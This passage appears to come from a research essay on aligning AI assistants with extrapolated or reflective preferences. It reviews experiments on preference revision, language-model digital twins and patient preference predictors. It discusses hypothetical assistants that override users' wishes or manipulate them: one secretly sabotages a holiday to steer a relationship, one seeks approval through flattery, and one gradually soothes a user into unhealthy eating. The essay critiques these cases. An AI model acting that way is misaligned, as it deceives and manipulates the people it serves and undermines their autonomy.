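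The last objective in the table lets the AI act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. For Bob and Diana, only inaction meets this condition. In the holiday example, the rule allows useful action. If even a user who was going to break up would rather spend the week somewhere pleasant, the assistant may book a nice hotel but not the horrible one. However, the model covers only versions a person could actually become, which excludes a self that has reflected for a thousand years. In a comment on *The self-unalignment problem*, one of the researchers behind the model wrote that aligning AI with meta-preferences seemed more workable than a "long reflection", though it would eventually run into the same conceptual limits.

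### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that alignment stop using preferences as its target. It accepts that an AI could sometimes aim at what a person would want with better information or more reflection. But people's preferences also change through drift, by their own decision, or when they take up a new way of life, and then the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. In these cases, extrapolation gives no reason to serve one set over the other.

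Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align an AI with the norms of its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone values. It helps the person make hard choices well without pretending to know which option is best, and it lets their values change without manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this but call it something else. When people rate a model's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they are judging how well the answers meet a standard, and mostly aren't reporting what they want for themselves.

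This handles the holiday case, because deciding the future of a relationship is not part of booking a trip. But it leaves some room for abuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and the holiday assistant could claim to be putting the person's values first. The separate norm of respecting the person's autonomy is meant to prevent this, so the view depends on how much weight that norm gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the full list of norms for society to work out.

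Newer papers mostly extend this critique. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that even methods designed for a plurality of values still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a deployed model keeps relying on data from the time of collection while its users change. A simulated deliberation is less static, but it also starts from the person's views at one moment, and the person may change while it runs. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that someone choosing a direction in life may still be learning what that future means to them and whether it is worth pursuing. If so, an AI that acts on a predicted answer cuts that learning short.

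### The case for overriding

Deferring to present wishes can also do harm, because something else may have shaped those wishes. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns what he wants, an AI that serves those wishes will keep him a believer and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them on his own.

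Addiction provides a strong case for resisting a present wish. Infante and colleagues, who are sceptical of inner agents in general, allow that a model of two conflicting systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Their attempts to quit are evidence against the craving. An instruction given in advance is better evidence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant refuses when she asks for fast food, it follows her earlier instruction but overrides her present wish. But she may have decided on reflection that the rule was too strict, so the assistant has to judge whether her request is a lapse or a change of mind.

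Cases of deception are often simpler. Someone about to send their savings to a fraudster posing as their bank doesn't want to give money to a fraudster. Infante and colleagues mention a milder and uncontroversial mistake, where households overpay for identical energy because the tariffs are complicated. In both cases the AI can point to a fact outside the person's head, such as who owns the account or what the bill comes to, whereas no such fact settles whether Joe prefers cake.

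An AI can at least test its predictions of regret when the regret would come quickly. If it predicts that someone will regret an angry email by tomorrow, they will both soon know whether it was right, and the AI can build up a record of its accuracy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant might dissuade a person who wishes harm on somebody out of anger, and might refuse a direct request to harm others.

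These cases rely on what the person has said or done, on a checkable fact, or on a forecast for next week, rather than on a thousand years of simulated thought. They mainly support warning, delaying and declining to help, which leave the person free to go ahead later or some other way. For example, a bank transfer held for a day can still go through the next morning. The horrible holiday has none of these features, and its method depends on the user not finding out.

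The hardest case is a person who is content with an addiction and has never tried to stop. An AI that intervened would have to rely on a prediction of what the person's idealized self would want, or on a view that addiction is bad for people whatever they want. *Positive Alignment* asks when an AI may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. It leaves both questions open.

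### Advice, ratification and small steps

An AI could run the deliberation and offer the outcome only as advice, as the ideal adviser does in philosophy. But advice is no use if the person can't understand it, and it does little for someone in the grip of an addiction. It can also do harm. Telling someone that they would leave their partner after years of simulated thought might cause a break-up. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a working system that infers people's deeper motivations from their interactions and acts on those motivations. The paper warns that AI systems often state subjective judgements with authority, and that users may dislike being perceived so closely, especially when the insight is critical. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes.

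A more cautious adviser would leave the question to the person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people lose or keep control when they use language models, has separate categories for replies that direct users back to their own values ("What matters most to you here?") and replies that explicitly leave the decision with them. Behaviour specifications for AI models can also support this caution. One example in *SpecEval* (2025) labels as bad an answer that favours persuading people "even when humans initially resist". But an assistant that only asked questions would withhold the simulation's result, which defeats the purpose of running it.

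Making the outcome a default goes a little further than advice. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) observes that some people stay in default retirement plans, which they are free to opt out of, because they never considered the choice. If an AI scheduled a resignation letter to go out on Friday unless the person objected, it would be counting inattention as agreement.

Ratification requires a definite yes before the AI acts. The AI therefore can't act on a correct result that the person rejects, even if they reject it only because a machine produced it. Ratification also rewards an AI for getting the yes. Carroll and colleagues note that training on people's approval can lead a language model to seek it through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. Asking more than once would help against passing moods, and Kanwal and Tran mention testing endorsement over a period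 instead of at a single moment. The person who decides every Sunday to leave their job would then have to agree on a Wednesday too, and again a month later. This would delay the decision, and some offers would expire in the meantime.

In the most cautious design, the AI supplies one fact or argument at a time and continues from the person's actual response. The person does the deliberating, so the AI has no finished outcome to impose, but the person's time and patience limit how far they can get. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* cites consumer research in which people prompted to think about trade-offs stated more stable preferences.

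Small steps can still add up to something the person would have refused at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of Alice's assistant that maximises her future satisfaction by soothing her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She ends up content with an outcome that might have horrified her beforehand. An assistant could do this so gradually that she approved of every step. One safeguard would be to tell her at the outset where the steps were likely to lead. This would take a long simulation of the kind this design was meant to avoid, but an error in it would then give her a false warning instead of ruining her holiday.

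## Experiments on how deliberation changes people's preferences

Leonard Savage reversed one of his two conflicting preferences after convincing himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden describe in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Simulated deliberation relies on the assumption that other people would also resolve their conflicting preferences if they had the chance. Maurice Allais, the economist who had set Savage the problem, thought that a sensible person could keep both preferences. He proposed to determine which choices are rational by observing how sensible people choose. Experimenters have since shown many people their own conflicting choices and let them choose again.

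### Savage's argument and Allais's

The axiom at issue, known as independence or the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two options should not depend on what they have in common. Savage's two choices differed only in such a shared part, so under the axiom he should have chosen the same way both times. Allais replied that only the first choice included a guaranteed fortune. A very prudent person might give up a chance of more money to keep a guarantee, yet take the riskier gamble when nothing is guaranteed.

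Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested arguments for and against Savage's axiom in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). In their first experiment, 29 people answered a version of Allais's problem, read an argument for the opposite of what they had done, and chose again. Breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call the results puzzling, because people rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing even in a problem where most of them followed the axiom.

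The gambles in the first experiment were imaginary and the sample was tiny. A later experiment repeated it with 147 people and real money.

| | Followed the axiom afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it at first (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
| Broke it at first (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

The share of people who broke the axiom was about 41% both before and after they read an argument, but 65 of the 147 people changed sides. Each person read only the argument against their first answer. The experiment stopped after one round, so we don't know whether those who switched would have switched back after reading the argument against their new answer.

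The arguments did change the kind of violation. People can break the axiom in the way Allais defended or in the opposite way, which nobody seems to have an argument for. The two kinds were about equally common at first, but afterwards 50 of the 61 violations were of Allais's kind. Reflection apparently removed many choices that people could not defend, as a supporter of long deliberation would hope, but people still disagreed over two defensible answers, following the axiom and breaking it in Allais's way.

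Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all of this. In another experiment that Benjamin and colleagues review, the experimenter trained people to understand three rules: the axiom, a rule based on Allais's reasoning, and a rule that conflicted with both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group still chose as Allais would have.

### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Benjamin and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the proposal because it confronts people with many of their own conflicts several times. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments, where the payoff was the amount they could spend each year from age 65. In the scenario, the student chose at age 35 between a safe portfolio and a risky one that was equally likely to do well or badly. At 50, the student chose again between a safer and a riskier course.

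The students saw these decisions in seven formats, including a decision by itself, a complete plan, a two-stage gamble, and a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds. Under expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility, the format should make no difference, but it often did. For example, students contradicted themselves in 26.1% of comparisons between two-stage gambles and their one-stage equivalents.

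Students then saw their conflicting choices side by side on a computer, with a question about whether the two situations were different enough to justify different answers. They could change one choice, both or neither. As a check, they also got this question about pairs of choices that already agreed. The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They brought conflicting choices into line 46.0% of the time but changed matching pairs only 1.9% of the time, so the question alone did not make them change their answers. They also revised 72.9% of their circular preferences, in which they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

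At the start, the median student had six conflicts out of a possible 19. By the end of the second session the median was one, and 33.8% of students had none, up from 4.0%. Some conflicts came back between the sessions. Choices were still changing after eight rounds of reconsideration, and Benjamin and colleagues do not know whether further rounds would have removed the remaining conflicts.

The process did not reduce violations of one principle, which says that a later decision should be the same whether or not the plan also involved turning down a safe option earlier. Students broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that some people really care how an outcome compares with what they gave up. Someone who has left a secure job, for example, might judge every later option against it. A simple model of this idea predicted that students would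 take more risk after passing up the safe option, but about as many became more cautious as became bolder.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the random error in the students' choices shrank by about 70%, with no clear change in how much risk they wanted to take on average. The raw choices did become slightly riskier, but in the model this is because the students made fewer mistakes. This is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that reflection mostly removed noise. The estimate assumes, though, that everyone's true preferences fit expected utility theory.

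The participants were students of about 21 thinking about hypothetical money forty years away. Benjamin and colleagues also point to flaws in their wording. Students read on screen that they had chosen one option in one question, "but" the other option in another, which hints at a mistake. The options also had the same letters in different formats, which may have suggested which choices ought to match.

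People may revise less when the decision is real. Benjamin and colleagues mention interviews in which researchers walked people on Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, through an official tool for finding the cheapest drug plan. Few wanted to switch. Some said a relative had chosen their plan. Others were satisfied enough with theirs and feared that a new one would turn out worse for some unforeseen reason.

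### Accepting a rule and breaking it

The Cornell students did not say in advance which principles they accepted. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether people regard their violations of such principles as mistakes, and contrasts two approaches. One, used by Slovic and Tversky, gives people arguments about a particular choice. The other first asks people whether they want to follow a rule in general, then shows them where they broke it.

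*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) introduced the second approach with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained six rules to them, using coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that this could determine what they were paid. On average, about 85% let the rule choose. Participants then made 33 lottery decisions selected to provoke violations of the rules.

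Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants each time they had broken a rule they accepted. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule to find out how readily people go along with rules. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only about 10% of participants accepted such rules. The table shows what people did about their violations in the laboratory and in a later online experiment with 500 people. The online experiment covered only independence and its opposite.

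| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All six rules** | 468 | **47%** | **13%** | **37%** |
| Choose the same way when the same question comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same favourite when another option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a shared part of two lotteries when it changes (branch independence) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
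| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| **All six opposite rules** | 124 | **20%** | **35%** | **33%** |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases people did both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

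Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. When participants resolved a conflict with a standard rule, they sided with the rule 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. But the overall figure of 47% depends on the mix of questions, because more than 60% of the violations involved the two rules that people were least willing to restore. If the six rules counted equally, the figure would be about 57%.

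The results for the last rule in the laboratory list also make it hard to treat an unrevised choice as a considered preference. Breaking this rule means taking a lottery that is worse at every level of prize, which few people would defend. It was the most popular rule, accepted by 90% of participants, yet they left almost half of their violations unrevised. They may have misunderstood the explanation or been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged a dollar for choosing without the rule, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last. A simulation wouldn't get tired, so extending a person's deliberation might well help here.

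The results for independence, the axiom Savage and Allais disagreed about, are harder to interpret. Online participants were as willing to change their choices to fit its opposite as to fit the axiom itself. They also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their lottery choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the axiom, compared with 27% and 30% of those who scored above average. If more careful reasoning led towards Savage's answer, the higher scorers should have favoured it more strongly than the lower scorers did.

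People who changed their choices also responded faster than those who dropped the rule, first clicking after 28 seconds instead of 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use a rule to settle decisions they find difficult. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling, and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. Someone who has been stuck on a career decision for years might also welcome a rule because it settles the decision, whether or not it fits what they want.

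In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found good evidence for only two of the six rules that people were more willing to correct violations of the rule than violations of its opposite. These were transitivity and keeping the same favourite when another option disappears. They then tested the second rule in a preregistered study of 451 new participants and confirmed the original result, with smaller effects.

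For some of the other four rules, there may be too little data to settle the matter. Few people accepted the opposite of choosing the same way twice, so the laboratory recorded only seven violations of that opposite rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people often don't notice that they have broken the more complicated rules, even after someone points it out. Of 86 papers they checked that cite the original experiment, 55 cite it to support treating violations as mistakes or to show that people are willing to correct them, and only a few examine whether the finding holds across rules or samples.

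### Preferences formed while answering

Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it while answering a question instead of recalling an existing one. Benjamin and colleagues' data contain some direct evidence of this. When students revised a conflicting choice, they picked a reason from a list. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38.4% they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want".

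Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the principle, since the second suggests that deliberation helped students understand their preferences. The second answer also fits Armstrong's worry that long questioning creates preferences. The new preference may well be better, but it is hard to describe as what the student had wanted all along.

People can also defend a view they never held. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. The experimenters then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two statements each person had rated, and asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

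Participants noticed many of the reversals, so the finding doesn't show that people have no moral convictions. But it makes a fluent explanation weak evidence that a conclusion came from the person's own values. If an AI reports an extrapolated preference and asks the person to approve it, the person might do so and give convincing reasons even if the AI got it wrong.

A simulation could give a person any amount of expertise, but expertise may not protect people from such influences. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers on moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem, where someone must decide whether to cause one death to prevent several. The order and wording of the cases shifted the philosophers' verdicts as much as they shifted other academics'. The effects were no smaller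 among philosophers who reported expertise on these questions or who said they had already held a stable opinion.

Some participants had to pause before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects either. Years of philosophical training are a stronger test of reflection than a short pause, which is a weak one. The result also bears on path dependence, because it suggests that the order of arguments can influence even people who know the arguments well.

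Seeing two descriptions of the same choice together may help a little. Benjamin and colleagues review two experiments that described a choice between treatments in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who chose the risky option fell between the shares for each description alone. This looks like a compromise between two influences, and we can't tell from it which description brought people closer to what they cared about. Some inconsistencies remain even when people consider both versions of a question together. For example, people demand proportionally more compensation for waiting for $10 than for waiting for $1,000, and asking about both amounts together did not reduce the difference.

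### Longer deliberation and later satisfaction

All of these experiments took a few hours at most, but America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019, lasted a long weekend. In a deliberative poll, a representative group of people give their opinions before and after they read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. More than 500 American registered voters attended this one and discussed five major political issues, while a control group answered the same questions without attending.

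*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2021) reports large changes of opinion, mostly towards agreement between the parties. Among Republicans, for instance, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Participants also became less hostile towards the other party. About a year later, they still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, so the difference in voting is not direct evidence that every change of opinion lasted.

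A change of that size in one weekend suggests that people's considered views can be far from their initial ones. But the participants received new facts, met people unlike themselves and spent days in civil company, all at once. The comparison with the control group measures the combined effect, so it can't separate what people learned from the influence of the group. Anyone simulating one person's motives would have to decide how much of the group's influence to include. The poll also concerned public policy, which participants may have thought about less than their own careers.

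A difference between two surveys doesn't show whether people's views improved. Benjamin and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of improvement in their two sessions. If reconsideration brings students closer to a stable set of preferences, their revised choices should agree across sessions more than their first choices did. Agreement was only slightly higher for the revised choices, at 72.2% compared with 68.1% for the first choices. Among students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, it was 77.7% compared with 72.5%.

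Nearly two thirds of the conflicts between the students' choices and the axioms therefore disappeared, but agreement with their own answers from a few weeks before or after rose by only about five percentage points. This supports Armstrong's warning against treating self-consistency as a sign of success. It would have been useful to ask the students whether they wanted to go back to their original choices. Benjamin and colleagues recommend doing this in future experiments, and also checking whether people's later decisions in real life match their reconsidered ones.

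One older experiment did follow people up after they had chosen. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a humorous picture. Students who first had to analyse why they liked or disliked the posters were more likely than the others to choose a humorous one, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

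Wilson and colleagues think that people who look for reasons concentrate on whatever is easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a picture is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with. These reasons change the person's attitude long enough to affect the choice, and then the original feeling returns. Other evidence on giving reasons is mixed. Benjamin and colleagues cite one experiment in which writing down reasons eliminated the effect of wording on a risky choice, and another report in which it only reduced it. They add that explaining one's reasoning tends to help with ordinary mathematics problems but can hurt with emotional decisions and puzzles that require insight.

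The same problem could arise in the job example. The person can easily give reasons for wanting security, such as the mortgage and the pension, but might struggle to explain why they want a different life. A simulation that worked mainly through verbal arguments could favour security just because the reasons for it are easier to state. Wilson and colleagues could detect the problem because the students could say how they felt after living with their posters for three weeks. After a simulated deliberation of a thousand years, we could only ask the real person, who would not have lived through any of it.

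## Experiments in which language models stand in for a person

An AI that could simulate a thousand years of someone's deliberation should also be able to predict how that person would answer a question today. Researchers can easily check the prediction by asking the person the same question. Several groups have tested language models this way, giving a model information about one person and instructing it to answer as that person would.

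### Two hours of interview

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. (The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The figures here come from a 2026 revision that uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.) The interviewer asked people for their life stories and then their views on society, making up follow-up questions as it went. Participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered everything again.

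The model then had to predict each person's survey answers without seeing them.

| Source of the prediction | Share of survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

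When asked again, people repeated only about four fifths of their own answers, so Park and colleagues use that figure as the benchmark instead of 100%. In 2024 they reported that interview-based simulations predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them. The best simulation now reaches about 92% on the same measure, but giving each question's most common answer would reach 75% without any information about the individual. The best simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is substantial for a model that never saw other participants' answers to the questions.

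Some of the success comes from working out facts. The interviews directly gave the answer to about one survey question in ten and provided a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences concern a person's circumstances more than what the person wants.

The models did worse at predicting choices in economic games, such as how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model given both the interview and the survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they behave when something is at stake. If so, two hours of talk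 about wanting a different life might help a model predict how the person with the job would answer a survey, but not whether they would resign.

### Digital twins and new questions

A simulation of this kind is often called a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building twins from over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Twins built from it were about 72% accurate on answers held back from the model, or 88% as accurate as the people themselves. But many of those questions came from well-known experiments, and the model's training data might have included descriptions of them.

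Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. For each answer, they measured accuracy as

*1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale*

For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. The correlation is high if the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

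| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers made almost no difference to accuracy. They raised the correlation, but a correlation of about 0.2 means the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

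Predictions can have high accuracy even when they reveal nothing about individuals. In an invented example, four people rate from 0 to 100 how much they would like a sabbatical.

| Person | Real answer | Same prediction for everyone | Twin's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 60 | 85 |
| Ben | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Cleo | 80 | 60 | 95 |
| Dan | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| **Average error** | | **15** | **15** |

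Both sets of predictions have an accuracy of 0.85. Predicting 60 for everyone doesn't show that Dan dislikes the idea. The twins rank all four people correctly, but their predictions are all too high. A simulated negotiation needs both the ranking and the levels to be right, because the outcome can depend on how strong a motive is as well as on who has more of it.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of the reported accuracy comes from predicting the average. They divide an answer into four parts:

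*answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular leaning on this question + noise*

A general tendency might be a habit of giving high ratings. A particular leaning is any other lasting difference, such as liking jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. Participants in *Twin-2K-500* had answered some questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could separate lasting differences between people from noise. Particular leanings made up 54.8% of the variation around the average answers, general tendencies 6.4% and noise 38.8%. The model recovered about a tenth of the particular leanings. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so most of what the model missed was recoverable.

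In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which hadn't seen other people's answers to those questions. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions between participants, the association with people's answers almost vanished, so the twins did contain some information about the people they simulated, but only a little. Changing the prompt or the model didn't add much, and training models on human answers made them worse at predicting people's particular leanings.

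Most partial preferences are specific leanings of this kind. A person's wish for their father's approval, or dread of a gap in their CV, may have little to do with their general personality, so a twin that is accurate on average could miss both.

Models predict group averages better than they predict individuals. *Position* (2025), a review arguing for the use of language models in social science, cites a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models estimated people's personalities from their writing, many gave estimates close to typical scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

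### Why the newer results look better

Park and colleagues' revised simulations seem more individual than this. When the model had both interviews and surveys, its answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and matched those of a simulation with no information about the person 64% of the time. When it had only demographic facts, it matched the person 61% of the time and the no-information simulation 75% of the time, so it resembled a generic respondent more than the person.

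The newer model and the interviews may both have contributed, but the kind of question probably matters too. Park and colleagues point out that surveys may predict attitudes well because they are "like predicting like". In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the model recovered far more of people's particular leanings on questions about support for policies than on other questions, although those leanings were about equally large in both. Political opinions tend to be correlated, so knowing some of them helps predict the rest.

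This is partly good news for the proposal, because its first step would collect many comparisons about the person's own work, money and family, which should be more useful for a career decision than a general questionnaire. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also cautions against treating the low correlations found so far as an upper limit for every possible twin. But a long deliberation would soon reach questions unlike any the person had answered, and Peng and colleagues' new studies are more relevant to those.

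### Errors that resemble better reasoning

Peng and colleagues found that twins often reasoned better than their originals. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they failed to reproduce some common inconsistencies in consumer choice. Park and colleagues found that simulated players in the economic games chose options closer to the ones that would earn the most money, and that richer information about the player didn't change this.

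That is an error when the goal is to predict ordinary behaviour. In a simulated deliberation it would be harder to notice, because the simulated person is supposed to reason better than the real one. Suppose a twin of the person with the job stops worrying about a year without a salary. The person might have come to the same view after longer thought, or the underlying model might never have reproduced the worry.

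Peng and colleagues' twins also differed from their originals in ways that are not improvements in reasoning. They trusted other people more, found targeted advertising less intrusive and were more accepting of hiring algorithms. They were also less accurate for people with lower incomes or less education. In Park and colleagues' survey results, combining interviews with other survey answers narrowed the accuracy gaps by income and education. But if a model leans even slightly towards its own typical views, that bias could affect many points in a long deliberation.

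### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Doctors already have to act on predicted preferences when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. Under a standard called substituted judgment, a surrogate (usually a relative) tries to decide as the patient would have. To test surrogates, researchers describe an imaginary illness to someone who can still speak, ask which treatments they would want, and have the surrogate predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% for studies involving cognitive impairment,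 with a range of 33% to 100%.

Human surrogates can also be accurate without being able to tell patients apart. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and surrogates predicted 96% of their answers correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Of the five patients who would have refused, the surrogates identified one. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

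*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In another of the study's scenarios, kappa was slightly below zero.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to test how well computer models could predict what treatment they would want after a cardiac arrest. The best model was right about 70.6% of the time. It did as well as the participants' relatives or better, according to *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich. The model was a statistical one trained on many people's answers and did not simulate an individual patient's thinking.

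Critics of such predictors object to relying on what similar people want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains the worry that basing treatment on a patient's age, race or income threatens the patient's autonomy, because the decision should reflect the patient's own values. To meet this objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the P4, a language model trained on material by or about the individual patient, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*.

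In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they argue that success in predicting other preferences makes the P4 plausible, and cite the 85% figure from the interview study. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 75%. Medical choices might also be more like the economic games, where interviews didn't help, than like survey questions.

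Some critics also argue that respecting patients means understanding the reasons for their preferences, and that a language model can't do this. Earp and colleagues reply that people don't form all their preferences by reasoning, and that whether a model can understand reasons depends on what "understand" means. They agree with another critic that the best way to find out whether a P4 would work is to build one.

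The P4's predictions would be difficult to check because the patient can't confirm them. Patients who recover may have been changed by the illness, and might answer differently than they would have before it. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, and where possible on people about to lose the ability to decide. This works because the P4 is meant to predict preferences that patients held while they could still express them. The same tests couldn't check the final result of a simulated deliberation, because the person has never held the preference it is meant to predict.

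Even a correct prediction of a patient's earlier wishes could be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Medical records can also be misleading. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and that this reflects historical mistrust of medicine as well as cultural differences. A model trained only on these orders could predict that a patient wants to be resuscitated when the lack of an order actually reflects mistrust.

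One suggestion that avoids many of these problems is to have a P4 draft an advance directive, a document that sets out what treatment someone would want, while the person is still well enough to correct it. The person with the job can always correct predictions in this way, so it is harder to justify acting on a prediction without asking them.

### Longer simulations and repeated runs

All these tests compare single answers, but a simulated deliberation would also have to keep track of thousands of earlier steps. Generative Agents, an early system from 2023, put 25 characters in a simulated town and recorded everything each one experienced. The characters could look up relevant memories, draw general conclusions from them and make plans. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, such agents lose coherence within hours of simulated time if they can't retrieve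 memories and reflect on them.

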